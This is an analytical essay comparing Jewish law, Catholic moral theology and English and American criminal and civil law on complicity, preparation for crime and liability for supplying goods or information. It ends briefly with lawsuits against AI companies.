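Jews could not sell frankincense to idolaters except in bundles weighing 300 dinars or more, since a buyer of that much was plainly a trader. The trader might still sell it to worshippers, but Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, answered that the verse forbids putting a stumbling block before the blind, not before somebody who may then put it before the blind. A large order counts in the buyer's favour here, whereas a large order of jars counted against him, so a seller can infer little from quantity without knowing what an honest customer would do with the goods.

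Abaye did not apply his rule so strictly that anyone could make a forbidden sale through a middleman. When his teacher Rabba sold a donkey to a Jew suspected of reselling animals to gentiles, which Jews were not supposed to do, Abaye persuaded him that this was as bad as selling to a gentile directly. Rabba ran after the buyer for three parasangs, roughly ten miles, but failed to catch him.

Medieval jurists tried to explain why selling through a middleman excused one seller and not another. The Rashba, in 13th-century Spain, said that Abaye's rule works only because the second sale is usually unlikely, so a Jew may not sell meat containing a forbidden sinew to a gentile butcher in a town where Jews buy from gentile butchers. The Ritva thought it mattered whether the final wrongdoer was Jewish, since Jews owe more to other Jews. Tosafot Rid, an Italian commentary that Ziring discusses, bases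 the distinction on what the last person knows. Someone who sins deliberately is responsible for himself, but a customer who buys a garment without knowing that it mixes wool and linen, as the law forbids, has had no chance to choose. The Rashba's explanation fits the frankincense case least well, because a trader who buys incense in bulk will very probably sell some of it to worshippers.

A second limit applies to rabbis as lawmakers. They may forbid something harmless to keep people from breaking biblical law, but they generally do not add a second precaution to protect the first. The usual example is poultry and cheese. Rav Yosef argued that the ban on eating them together must be biblical, because if it were only rabbinic, the sages would not also have banned putting them on the same table. Abaye disagreed, arguing that someone who puts chicken and cheese on a table will eventually put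 beef and cheese there and eat them, which breaks biblical law, so the table rule guards directly against the biblical offence.

Abaye's defence could justify almost any extra precaution. Hadran's *We Do Not Decree a Second Decree Upon The First* (2026) collects other defences. Tosafot admitted that the sages sometimes put one decree on top of another. Maimonides held that a court could pass both decrees together if it saw that the first would not survive without the second, but could not add the second later. So the principle is better at stopping a slow build-up of rules than at preventing a broad rule at the start.

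Maimonides' code, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*, has a more useful check, which requires a court to consider first whether most of the community can live with a decree. A decree that most people never adopt is void. The court must also announce that the rule is a precaution, because presenting it as biblical law would be adding to the Torah. Jewish Encyclopedia's *Gezerah* says the rabbis forbade breeding small cattle in Palestine but not large cattle, because large cattle were too difficult to import.

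### Catholic rules on cooperation

Catholic theologians dealt with many of the same cases. Thomas Aquinas's rule in the *Summa Theologiae* (13th century) is close to the Mishnah's rule about tools. He wrote that a craftsman sins if he makes something that people can use only for sin, such as an idol, but not if he makes swords or arrows, which people can use well or badly. He added that if people mostly misuse a product, the ruler should drive the trade out of the city, even though the craft is not wrong in itself.

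Alphonsus Liguori, an 18th-century theologian whose *Theologia Moralis* became a standard work, gave the distinctions their usual form. Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's bad will, and no reason can justify it. Material cooperation means contributing to the bad act without intending it. It is permissible if what the helper does is good or neutral in itself and he has a reason proportionate to how grave the sin is and how close his help comes to it. Selling a burglar a ladder a month before the burglary is remote cooperation, so it requires a much weaker reason than steadying the ladder for him, which is proximate.

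The classic Catholic case is a servant who carries a ladder for his master. In 1679 the Holy Office, under Pope Innocent XI, condemned 65 propositions that it considered too lax. One concerned a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a young woman, by lending his shoulders, carrying a ladder or opening a door. It stated that the servant commits no mortal sin if he fears serious loss, such as ill-treatment, angry looks or dismissal. By condemning it, the Holy Office ruled that the fear of losing one's job does not justify helping so closely with so grave a wrong. It did not say what would, and theologians went on arguing about a servant whose master threatens to kill him.

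One difficulty with Liguori's test is that any helper can say he did not intend the result. Catholic writers usually reply that some acts have no other purpose. A man who keeps watch while his friends rob a bank can't claim that he only meant to stand in the street. This reply helps least with dual-use goods, because supplying them does have another purpose, so those cases depend mostly on whether the helper has a proportionate reason.

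An occasion of sin is a person, place or thing that tempts somebody, and the idea has more in common with blocking the means. In a proximate occasion the person usually sins, and in a remote one he rarely does. Catholics must avoid proximate occasions if they can, but need not avoid remote ones, since practically everything in ordinary life is a remote occasion of some sin. The 1679 decree was strict here as well, rejecting the claim that a useful or honourable reason allows a person to stay in a proximate occasion. For example, a man who always gets drunk at a certain tavern can't use the good business he does there as a reason to keep going. However, the rule concerns his own weakness, and it shouldn't be applied unchanged to the landlord, who has to consider many customers with different habits.

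### Help that is available elsewhere

A papal ruling on abortion counselling in Germany shows how far the two traditions can differ. Under a 1995 law, no one was punished for an abortion in the first twelve weeks if the woman had first attended counselling and obtained a certificate to prove it. Catholic centres counselled women to continue their pregnancies and then issued the certificate. In January 1998 Pope John Paul II asked the German bishops to stop issuing certificates but to keep counselling. The certificate truthfully recorded that the counselling had taken place, but the law had made it a condition of the abortion, and the Pope thought that issuing it drew the Church into carrying out that law.

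Many of the bishops wanted to keep issuing the certificate because it brought in women who would not otherwise have spoken to a Catholic counsellor, and some of those women kept their pregnancies. In 1999 the centres tried adding a sentence saying that nobody could use the certificate for a legal abortion. The authorities accepted the certificates anyway, and the Pope insisted that the Church withdraw. Lay Catholics founded an association, Donum Vitae, to continue issuing them.

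A woman who was refused a certificate at a Catholic centre could get one at another centre. Under the river test, the certificate would therefore fall outside the biblical ban, whatever a rabbi thought of the abortion, and the Ketav Sofer would lift the lesser ban too, because the help came beforehand. For a Catholic following Liguori, the other centres make helping easier to justify, but the helper still needs a proportionate reason. But a Catholic with a grave enough reason may sometimes give material help that the wrongdoer could not have got from anyone else. Lifnei iver has no such general exception, though Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a 20th-century authority, allowed hosts to feed a guest who would not say the blessing, because refusing could turn him against religion altogether.

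Neither tradition is uniform. Aquinas wrote that someone who deposits money with a usurer shares the usurer's guilt if the usurer has no other funds to lend, but does not sin if the usurer has plenty and the depositor only wants a safe place for his money. This is nearly the same as the river test. Aquinas also allowed a person in need to borrow from a professional usurer, who would have lent at interest to somebody anyway. Jewish law forbids paying interest as well as charging it, and Yeshivat Har Etzion reports a dispute over whether the borrower also breaks lifnei iver when the lender could easily have found another customer. One authority says he does not, which agrees with the river test, but the *Mishneh Le-Melech* holds that he does.

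## Criminal law on preparing for a crime

Criminal courts usually step in later than religious law did for a potter who sold one customer forty oil jars in the seventh year. This is partly because criminal courts can imprison people, whereas the potter answered mainly to his rabbi and neighbours. In England and most of the United States, a man who buys rope because he plans to tie somebody up normally commits no crime by buying it.

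A man who buys rope to commit a crime looks like anyone else buying rope, so a court that punished the purchase would have to guess at his intent. Even if it guessed correctly, he might not have gone through with the crime, because people who plan crimes often lose their nerve or think better of it. Punishing the purchase would also give him less reason to stop, since he would already be guilty. A diary that set out the plan would show what he wanted when he wrote it, but he could still abandon the plan afterwards.

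The exceptions are inchoate offences, such as attempt and conspiracy, which a person commits before the intended harm occurs. Under England's Criminal Law Act 1977, two people who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agree, even if they drop the plan the next day. A lone planner who has bought everything he needs may therefore be innocent, while two people who have only agreed on a plan are guilty. The usual defence of this rule is that recruiting someone to a crime shows serious intent, and that each partner then makes it harder for the other to withdraw. That is often true, though a drunken agreement in a pub is probably weaker evidence of intent than a year of solitary preparation. English law also punishes encouraging or assisting another person's crime, which matters mostly for suppliers.

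### Five tests and a school in Brighton

Courts have never found a sharp line between preparing for a crime and attempting it. The main tests give different answers in the case of Gary Geddes, who went into the lavatories of a Brighton school he had no connection to. He had a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and masking tape. He left after staff noticed him, and had not spoken to any pupil. Prosecutors argued that he had meant to kidnap one, and a jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment.

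Under the oldest test, a person attempts a crime only when he has done the last act that depends on him. In an English case of 1855, a baker named Eagleton had a contract to supply bread to the poor, who paid him with tickets that he exchanged for money. He supplied underweight loaves and handed in the tickets, but the parish discovered the fraud before paying him. The judges upheld his conviction because he had nothing left to do. Geddes would be innocent under this test because he still had almost everything left to do. Applied strictly, the test protects anyone who might still change his mind, but it gives absurd results when a crime is committed in stages. A poisoner who planned to kill with ten small doses would not be guilty of an attempt until he gave the tenth.

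The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes preferred to consider how dangerously close the defendant had come to success. Under his approach, a court weighs how near the crime was, how serious it would have been and how likely it was to happen, so an act can count as an attempt earlier when the harm is worse. Geddes was a short walk from children, and kidnapping is very serious. But American courts have often wanted the victim to be within reach. In 1927 New York's highest court overturned the conviction of Charles Rizzo because he never found his intended victim. He and three other men, two of them armed, had driven around looking for a man carrying a payroll. A court that followed *Rizzo* would probably acquit Geddes too.

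John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, argued in the 1920s that the act itself must show what the defendant intends, even if he has confessed. The English lawyer J. W. C. Turner suggested imagining the defendant's conduct as a silent film. If the film stops partway and the audience can think of only one ending, the defendant has made an attempt. A film of Geddes would look sinister, but it could end in robbery, an assault or his own suicide, so this unequivocality test probably clears him of attempting false imprisonment. The test protects people whose conduct merely looks odd, but it also protects any criminal whose early steps all look ordinary, even if he has written down his plan in plain terms.

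New Zealand's parliament later dropped Salmond's test, and the country's courts now use evidence of intention to help classify the act. An update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018) quotes a New Zealand ruling that a merely preparatory act stays preparatory even when the intention is clear. But the court said that judges who know the plan can tell with more certainty how far the defendant had got with it. A man waiting outside a bank may be early for an appointment or about to rob it, and a court could not tell which from where he is standing.

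The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many states have drawn on, has the broadest of the five tests. It requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the defendant's criminal purpose. The court looks mainly at what the defendant has done rather than what he still had to do. The Code lists conduct that can qualify, including lying in wait, unlawfully entering the place where the crime is to happen, and carrying materials there that have no lawful purpose in the circumstances. Geddes did at least two of these things, so he would very probably be guilty. The man who has only bought rope would not be guilty, because the purchase does almost nothing to corroborate a criminal purpose.

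Since a broad test catches more people who might have stopped, the Code gives a defence to anyone who completely and voluntarily abandons the crime. Leaving because somebody has seen you doesn't count as voluntary, so the defence would not have helped Geddes. English law has no such defence once an attempt is complete.

Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a defendant is guilty of an attempt only if he intends the crime and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Geddes, who had trespassed at a school but never approached a pupil. Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice, thought there was little doubt about what Geddes intended, but he distinguished between a person who has actually tried to commit the offence and one who has only got ready, put himself in position or equipped himself. According to the summary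 in LCCSA's *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), the trespass and the contents of Geddes's rucksack were not enough.

The result depends heavily on how the law defines the intended crime. In *R v Toothill*, the same court upheld a conviction for attempted burglary against a man who had gone into a garden and knocked on the door. A burglar commits the crime by entering the building, so Toothill had almost begun, whereas false imprisonment begins only when the offender confines somebody.

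The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a new offence of criminal preparation in 2007, partly because of *Geddes*, but dropped the idea after lawyers and judges objected. Even without that offence, the school did not have to let Geddes stay. A teacher could order him out, and a shopkeeper who knew his plan could refuse to sell him the rope, without waiting for him to approach a child. The attempt tests determine when the state may convict someone. Most other ways of stopping him would harm him far less than a conviction, so people can justify them earlier and on weaker evidence.

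### Terrorism offences that begin earlier

For some crimes, legislators have made preparation itself an offence. Under section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, a person commits an offence if he intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and does anything to prepare. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Buying rope with that intention would be enough, and prosecutors don't have to show that he had chosen a target or a date. In effect, guilt depends on what he intended rather than on how close he came to an attack. This protects ordinary shoppers, provided juries can identify intention reliably, but it doesn't protect people who change their minds, because a man who buys a map for an attack has committed the offence even if he burns it the next morning.

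Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information that would probably help somebody carry out or prepare a terrorist act. In *R v G*, decided in March 2009, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant had control of a record likely to give practical help to a terrorist, and that he knew he had it and what kind of information it contained. They don't have to prove his intention, which matters only if he offers it as an excuse.

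G was a prisoner with a mental illness who had collected information about explosives and drawn up plans to bomb a local army centre. He said he had done it to provoke the prison officers. The Lords held that neither this motive nor his illness could be a reasonable excuse, so he had no defence even if a jury believed him.

The Lords heard his case together with that of Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian man whom police in Birmingham had found with files that included an al-Qaeda training manual. *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), a European Court of Human Rights decision, records his explanation that he had downloaded much of the material while looking into military training, because he was thinking of joining the Gambian army. The Court of Appeal had recently ruled, in another case, that any purpose unconnected with terrorism was a reasonable excuse. The Lords rejected that reading, pointing out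 that it would excuse a burglar who possessed details of the Home Secretary's security system so that he could steal her jewellery. They left juries to decide what was reasonable on the facts of each case.

The Lords were right about the burglar, but their ruling left Jobe unable to tell whether he was guilty. He had pleaded guilty in 2008, withdrew the plea when the Court of Appeal's ruling seemed to give him a defence, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords rejected that defence. By then he had spent over two years in custody, and a judge had indicated a sentence that would free him almost at once. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the offence was too vague, but the court rejected the complaint, reasoning that a new offence is always somewhat uncertain until courts have interpreted it.

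In *R v AY* (2010), published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal described the information covered by section 58 as of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". This resembles Rav Zevid's answer about Indian iron, since it narrows the offence to exclude railway timetables and street maps. The court also held, according to LCCSA's *R v AY* (2010), that intending to use the information for the lawful defence of others could be a reasonable excuse. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen, but also specified that journalism and academic research are reasonable excuses.

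People whose reasons look strange to a jury still risk conviction. Dinesson (2022), in *(Un)reasonable excuses*, argues for reforming section 58, with particular attention to how courts have treated autistic defendants. A teenager may collect manuals out of intense interest in the subject, with no wish to hurt anyone, and a defence that depends on what strangers find reasonable may do little to help him.

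### Structuring

American banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. Structuring means dividing cash transactions to avoid that report, and the division itself is a crime even if the money was honestly earned and each deposit and the total would otherwise be lawful. As with the two contracts in the double sale, the wrong appears only when someone considers the pieces together, but here Congress has prohibited it by statute. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

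Congress created the offence in 1986 because drug traffickers were sending people from bank to bank with sums just below the threshold, and several appeal courts had held that this was legal. The most important case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), involved a gambling debt rather than drugs. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

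The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off $76,000. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy a check, but they cancelled when staff said they would have to report the two purchases. The scheme therefore depended on using many banks. A bank that adds together a customer's transactions is a stateful monitor, but it cannot count the checks he buys at other banks.

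Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had meant to avoid them, but said he had not known that this was a crime. The statute at that time punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the justices divided five to four over that word. Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. She reasoned that "willfully" would otherwise add nothing, because the offence already required that the defendant meant to evade the report.

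She also denied that structuring is obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because a single larger deposit would trigger a report that could lead to a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a record of his cash would attract burglars, or want to hide his wealth from a former wife. Americans had long divided payments to avoid other laws without committing any offence. When the Stamp Act of 1862 taxed checks of twenty dollars or more, a man who owed twenty dollars could write two checks for ten. The Treasury had considered making banks warn customers about the structuring offence, but withdrew the proposal.

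Justice Blackmun's dissent relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He added that anyone who divides tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates such transactions, so he can hardly complain of being surprised. This argument is convincing for Ratzlaf, because a casino official and several banks had told him about the reports, but less so for the shopkeeper, who may know that the bank must report without suspecting that it is illegal for her to avoid the report.

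According to *2033. Structuring*, an entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the ruling forced the government to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the word "willfully" for structuring offences, effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the decision. Since then prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant knew of the reporting duty and acted to evade it, so the shopkeeper in Ginsburg's example would now be guilty.

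The government then acted against many people like her. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, examined seizures by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Civil forfeiture lets investigators take structured money even if the owner is never convicted of a crime. The money came from a lawful source in 91 per cent of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could determine its source. The owners ran businesses such as restaurants, jewellery shops and petrol stations. Prosecutors had encouraged "quick hits", meaning fast seizures that owners would settle, because cases against drug traffickers took longer.

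Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after taking their money. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered them. The government kept $17.1 million from 231 cases involving lawful money, or about $74,000 a case. Some of these owners had certainly broken the law, since the offence doesn't depend on where the money comes from. The figures also don't measure what share of all structurers are honest, because investigators chose easy cases. But the IRS ran the programme to disrupt criminal enterprises, and judged by that purpose, most of these seizures were mistakes.

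In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money in structuring cases except in special circumstances. Investigations that led to civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the 2014 financial year to 22 in the next. Money Laundering News (2017) reported on a bill that would write a similar limit into law, and Congress enacted such a limit in 2019. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it comes from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime, but the offence of structuring is as broad as it was before.

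*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by the Treasury's financial crime office (FinCEN) and the banking regulators, states that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a report of suspicious activity. The bank must file one if it has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the threshold.

The threshold also matters because inflation has made it cover smaller and smaller businesses. When Congress passed the reporting law in 1970, $10,000 bought what more than $80,000 buys today. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000. It was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties were urging the Treasury to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

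### Fair imputation and the limits of prevention

Andreas von Hirsch's 1996 essay *Extending the Harm Principle* makes the best-known argument against punishing people this early. He thought legislators should do more than weigh the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the value of the conduct. Before punishing someone for a harm that depends on a later choice, the state must also explain why that harm is fairly his responsibility, a requirement von Hirsch called fair imputation. If the later choice belongs to another person, the defendant must be involved in it in some way, for example by encouraging it, and not merely have made it easier or been able to predict it. If the later choice is the defendant's own, punishing him now treats him as someone who cannot be trusted to decide against the crime.

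This argument has little force against section 5, because the defendant himself intends the harm, though he loses the chance to decide against it. It is much stronger against section 58, which imprisons a collector with no violent purpose because of what a terrorist could do with his manual, even though the collector has not encouraged any terrorist. Structuring is harder to classify. The depositor deprives the government of a report at once, so that harm doesn't depend on anyone's further choice. But the government wants the reports mainly because other people launder money, and a shopkeeper whose savings it seizes bears much of the burden of catching them.

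Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), accept that a state has a duty to protect people and may sometimes criminalise conduct before any harm, but they want limits on how it does so. They argue that a person should be held responsible for what others may do only if he is sufficiently involved in it or has a particular duty to prevent it. The further the conduct is from the harm, the stronger the case for requiring proof of intention. The offence should also be clear enough that people know beforehand what it forbids, without having to trust prosecutors to leave harmless cases alone. Section 58 fits these limits badly. In *R v G* the Lords took some comfort from the rule that the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to each case, but this did not help Jobe predict what a jury would think of his interest in the Gambian army.

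Defenders of early offences can reply that waiting is dangerous when the last stage of a crime takes minutes and could kill dozens of people. If the police had watched Geddes until he approached a child, they might have been close enough to intervene. They can't count on that with a bomber, and under a closeness test they might have to arrest him before they could convict him or risk acting too late to save anyone. The state also has harsher alternatives to prosecution. Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial from 2001, and from 2005 it used control orders, which put suspects under curfews and other restrictions without a conviction. A defendant charged under section 5 at least gets a jury trial, in which the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

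That is a good argument for section 5, although Parliament kept control orders until 2011 and then replaced them with similar measures, so the new offence existed alongside the alternatives. It is a much weaker argument for section 58. Police in Britain may arrest a suspected terrorist without naming a specific offence, so they could investigate a man with a bomb-making manual even if possessing it were legal. If they found that he meant to use it, they could charge him under section 5.

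## Legal liability for supplying lawful goods and information

The tests for attempt determine when a man who buys rope to tie somebody up becomes a criminal, but they don't cover the shopkeeper who only sold him the rope. American courts worked out when such a supplier is guilty mainly in three cases between 1940 and 1967.

### Sugar, morphine and a telephone service

In the late 1930s prosecutors charged 68 people with conspiring to run illegal stills near Utica, New York. Five of those convicted had only sold sugar, yeast or cans. Some of them probably knew where the goods were going, and one refused a distiller credit because his business was "too risky". An appeals court overturned the five convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) upheld that decision. Conspiracy requires an agreement, so a grocer who sells sugar to a distiller doesn't join a conspiracy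 he doesn't know about. The ruling is narrow, because prosecutors had not charged the suppliers with assisting the distilling, and the Court did not decide what would follow if they had known of the conspiracy.

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. Direct Sales was a drug wholesaler in Buffalo that sold by post, and its customer John Tate was a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was getting at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, which exceeded that amount by a factor of

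$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 2 \times 12}{400} = 300$$

The government calculated that he could have given out 400 doses a day, or one for every five people in town.

A federal agent had warned the company in 1936 that its morphine was reaching illegal markets. According to the U.S. District Court that tried the case, its officers answered that they sold only to registered buyers on official order forms. They stopped advertising lots of 5,000 and limited each of Tate's orders to 1,000 tablets. But when he put 1,100 on one form, the company sent 1,000 and advised him to reorder the rest on a separate form. Three days later he ordered and received another 1,000, since the limit applied to each order and not to his total purchases.

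The Supreme Court relied heavily on the difference between morphine and sugar. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order is suspicious at most, whereas morphine sold outside the legal trade goes mainly to addicts. The same facts can therefore prove that a morphine wholesaler knew of a buyer's crime even if they would prove little about a grocer. The Court still required more than knowledge, and found it in the company's sales methods. Lawful demand for morphine, unlike demand for sugar, hardly grows when the price falls, so the company's half-price discounts on bulk orders mostly promoted illegal sales. In a footnote, the Court suggested that a seller who knew about the crime but only filled occasional orders might not have been convicted.

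The third supplier, Louis Lauria, ran a telephone answering service that several prostitutes used. He told police that a competitor had 60 or 70 prostitutes on its books while he had only nine or ten. He also admitted that he had been a client of one customer, who paid for 500 calls a month, and so knew she was a prostitute. His knowledge was therefore not in dispute, and in *People v. Lauria* (1967) the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether he intended to further her business.

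The court held that a supplier's intention can be shown by direct evidence, such as his advising a customer on how to commit the crime. Without such evidence, judges can infer intention from a special interest in the crime. Suppliers with such an interest include a landlord who charges a prostitute a grossly inflated rent, a maker of marked cards, which have no honest use, and a company like Direct Sales, whose sales far exceeded any lawful demand. Lauria charged his normal price for a service that nurses and nightclub singers also used, and nobody showed that prostitutes made up an unusual share of his business, so the charge against him failed.

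His knowledge alone might have been enough to make him liable if callers had been using his service for a more serious crime, such as collecting a ransom or distributing heroin. The same might be true of a petrol seller who knew that his customer was making firebombs. But prostitution was only a misdemeanour, and the court thought that making every business police minor offences would disrupt daily life more than the offences did. It did not decide whether knowledge is enough for every felony.

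Judges have disagreed about why a supplier's stake should matter. In *United States v. Falcone*, the Second Circuit's ruling in the Utica case, Learned Hand wrote that a helper must in some sense make the venture his own. Another appeals court replied the same year, in *Backun v. United States*, that a man who sells a gun to somebody he knows is planning a murder has helped with the murder even if he charges the usual price. *Backun* has the better argument about murder, and *Lauria* more or less accepts it for grave crimes. For lesser crimes, a stake is useful evidence that the supplier wanted the crime to happen, and requiring one lets grocers keep selling sugar.

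### England's broader offences

Under English law, a supplier can be guilty of an offence because of what he believes. Under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence if he does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime and intends to encourage or assist it. Under section 45, he commits an offence even without that intention if he believes that the crime will be committed and that his act will help. Section 46 covers a person who believes that somebody will commit one of several crimes but doesn't know which, such as a driver who takes armed men to a house without knowing whether they plan robbery or murder.

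The supplier can be guilty even if the crime never happens, and generally faces the same maximum sentence as the person who would have committed it. A grocer who was sure that his customer was distilling illegally could therefore be guilty in England for the kind of sale that did not amount to conspiracy in the Utica case. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of Omar Sadique, whose business supplied chemicals such as benzocaine, a legal anaesthetic that drug dealers mix with cocaine.

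Belief that a crime will happen is still a hard test to meet in a case against someone who sells to many people. A shopkeeper who sells 10,000 kitchen knives may be sure that somebody will misuse one, but believes each buyer will probably use the knife for cooking. Someone who publishes instructions to 10,000 readers is arguably at greater legal risk, because a single act reaches all of them and he may well believe that it will help one of them commit a crime.

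The Act also limits liability for indirect help, much as Abaye allowed bulk sales of frankincense to traders. A person does not commit an offence under section 45 by helping an intermediary if he believes only that he is helping the intermediary to assist a crime. He may still be guilty if he believes that his act will assist the final crime.

Section 50 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* gives a defence to anyone who can prove that he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he knew them, or as he reasonably believed them to be. The court must consider how serious the expected crime was and what purpose and authority the defendant claims to have had. According to the Act's official notes, this list is not exhaustive. One of the Law Commission's examples was a motorist who changes lanes to let a speeding driver pass. He knowingly assists an offence, but nobody would want him to block the road.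 A shopkeeper has less certainty, because she bears the burden of proof and, like Jobe with his training manual, can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

### Instructions for a crime

Information differs from sugar because one text can reach thousands of readers and because the US Constitution protects speech. Congress allowed for both when it passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p) in 1999. The law applies to anyone who teaches or distributes information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. They commit a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or if they know that the particular person they are giving it to intends to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who only suspects that one of his many students might someday build a bomb therefore does not break this law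 by teaching them.

Intention can be hard to prove even when the speaker has a criminal record. In 2003 Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had been to prison for arson, gave a public talk in San Diego and answered a question about how he had made his incendiary device. Prosecutors charged him under the 1999 law. He said he had only described his past, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty.

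The best-known civil case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry, a hired killer, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following instructions in a manual called *Hit Man*. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book for murder. Few publishers would concede this, so the case is weak authority against anyone who sells information for ordinary reasons. The judges warned that foreseeing or knowing that information could be misused might not be enough for liability, but they thought a jury could infer Paladin's intention from the book and its marketing. Paladin settled in 1999 and withdrew the book.

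Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. An appeals court rejected their claim, holding that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book.

### Suppliers with millions of customers

A company with millions of customers can be almost certain that some of them are criminals without knowing which ones. The Supreme Court has considered this situation three times since 2023 and ruled for the supplier each time.

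In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Court unanimously held that aiding and abetting requires culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and no allegation linked their help closely to the attack. The Court allowed that a supplier of especially dangerous goods might be liable, and cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison. It also treated help and a guilty mind as partly interchangeable, so a plaintiff who proves very direct help needs to prove less about the defendant's state of mind.

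In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), which concerned plainly dangerous goods, Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A 2005 law protects gun makers from most suits over the misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly helped somebody break the gun laws. The Court held unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help, because it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and failing to stop bad dealers was only indifference. The gun makers sold mostly to distributors, who sold to dealers, whereas Direct Sales had mailed morphine directly to Tate.

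In the third case, record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally, and in 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the justices unanimously reversed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox had neither induced the copying nor offered a service tailored to it. SCOTUSblog explains that under Justice Thomas's test, a service is not tailored to copying if it has substantial lawful uses, as an internet connection obviously does. Cox had far more warnings than Direct Sales, but it charged a flat fee, so it earned nothing extra when a subscriber copied a song.

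Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability more than it needed to. Her opinion draws on the Twitter and gun cases, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what users do.

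### Lawsuits over AI answers

These three rulings limit liability for taking part in someone else's wrong. They don't remove liability for negligence, which depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done, or for a defective product, which can arise without fault. Most suits against AI companies rely on negligence and product defects. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers by September 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026).

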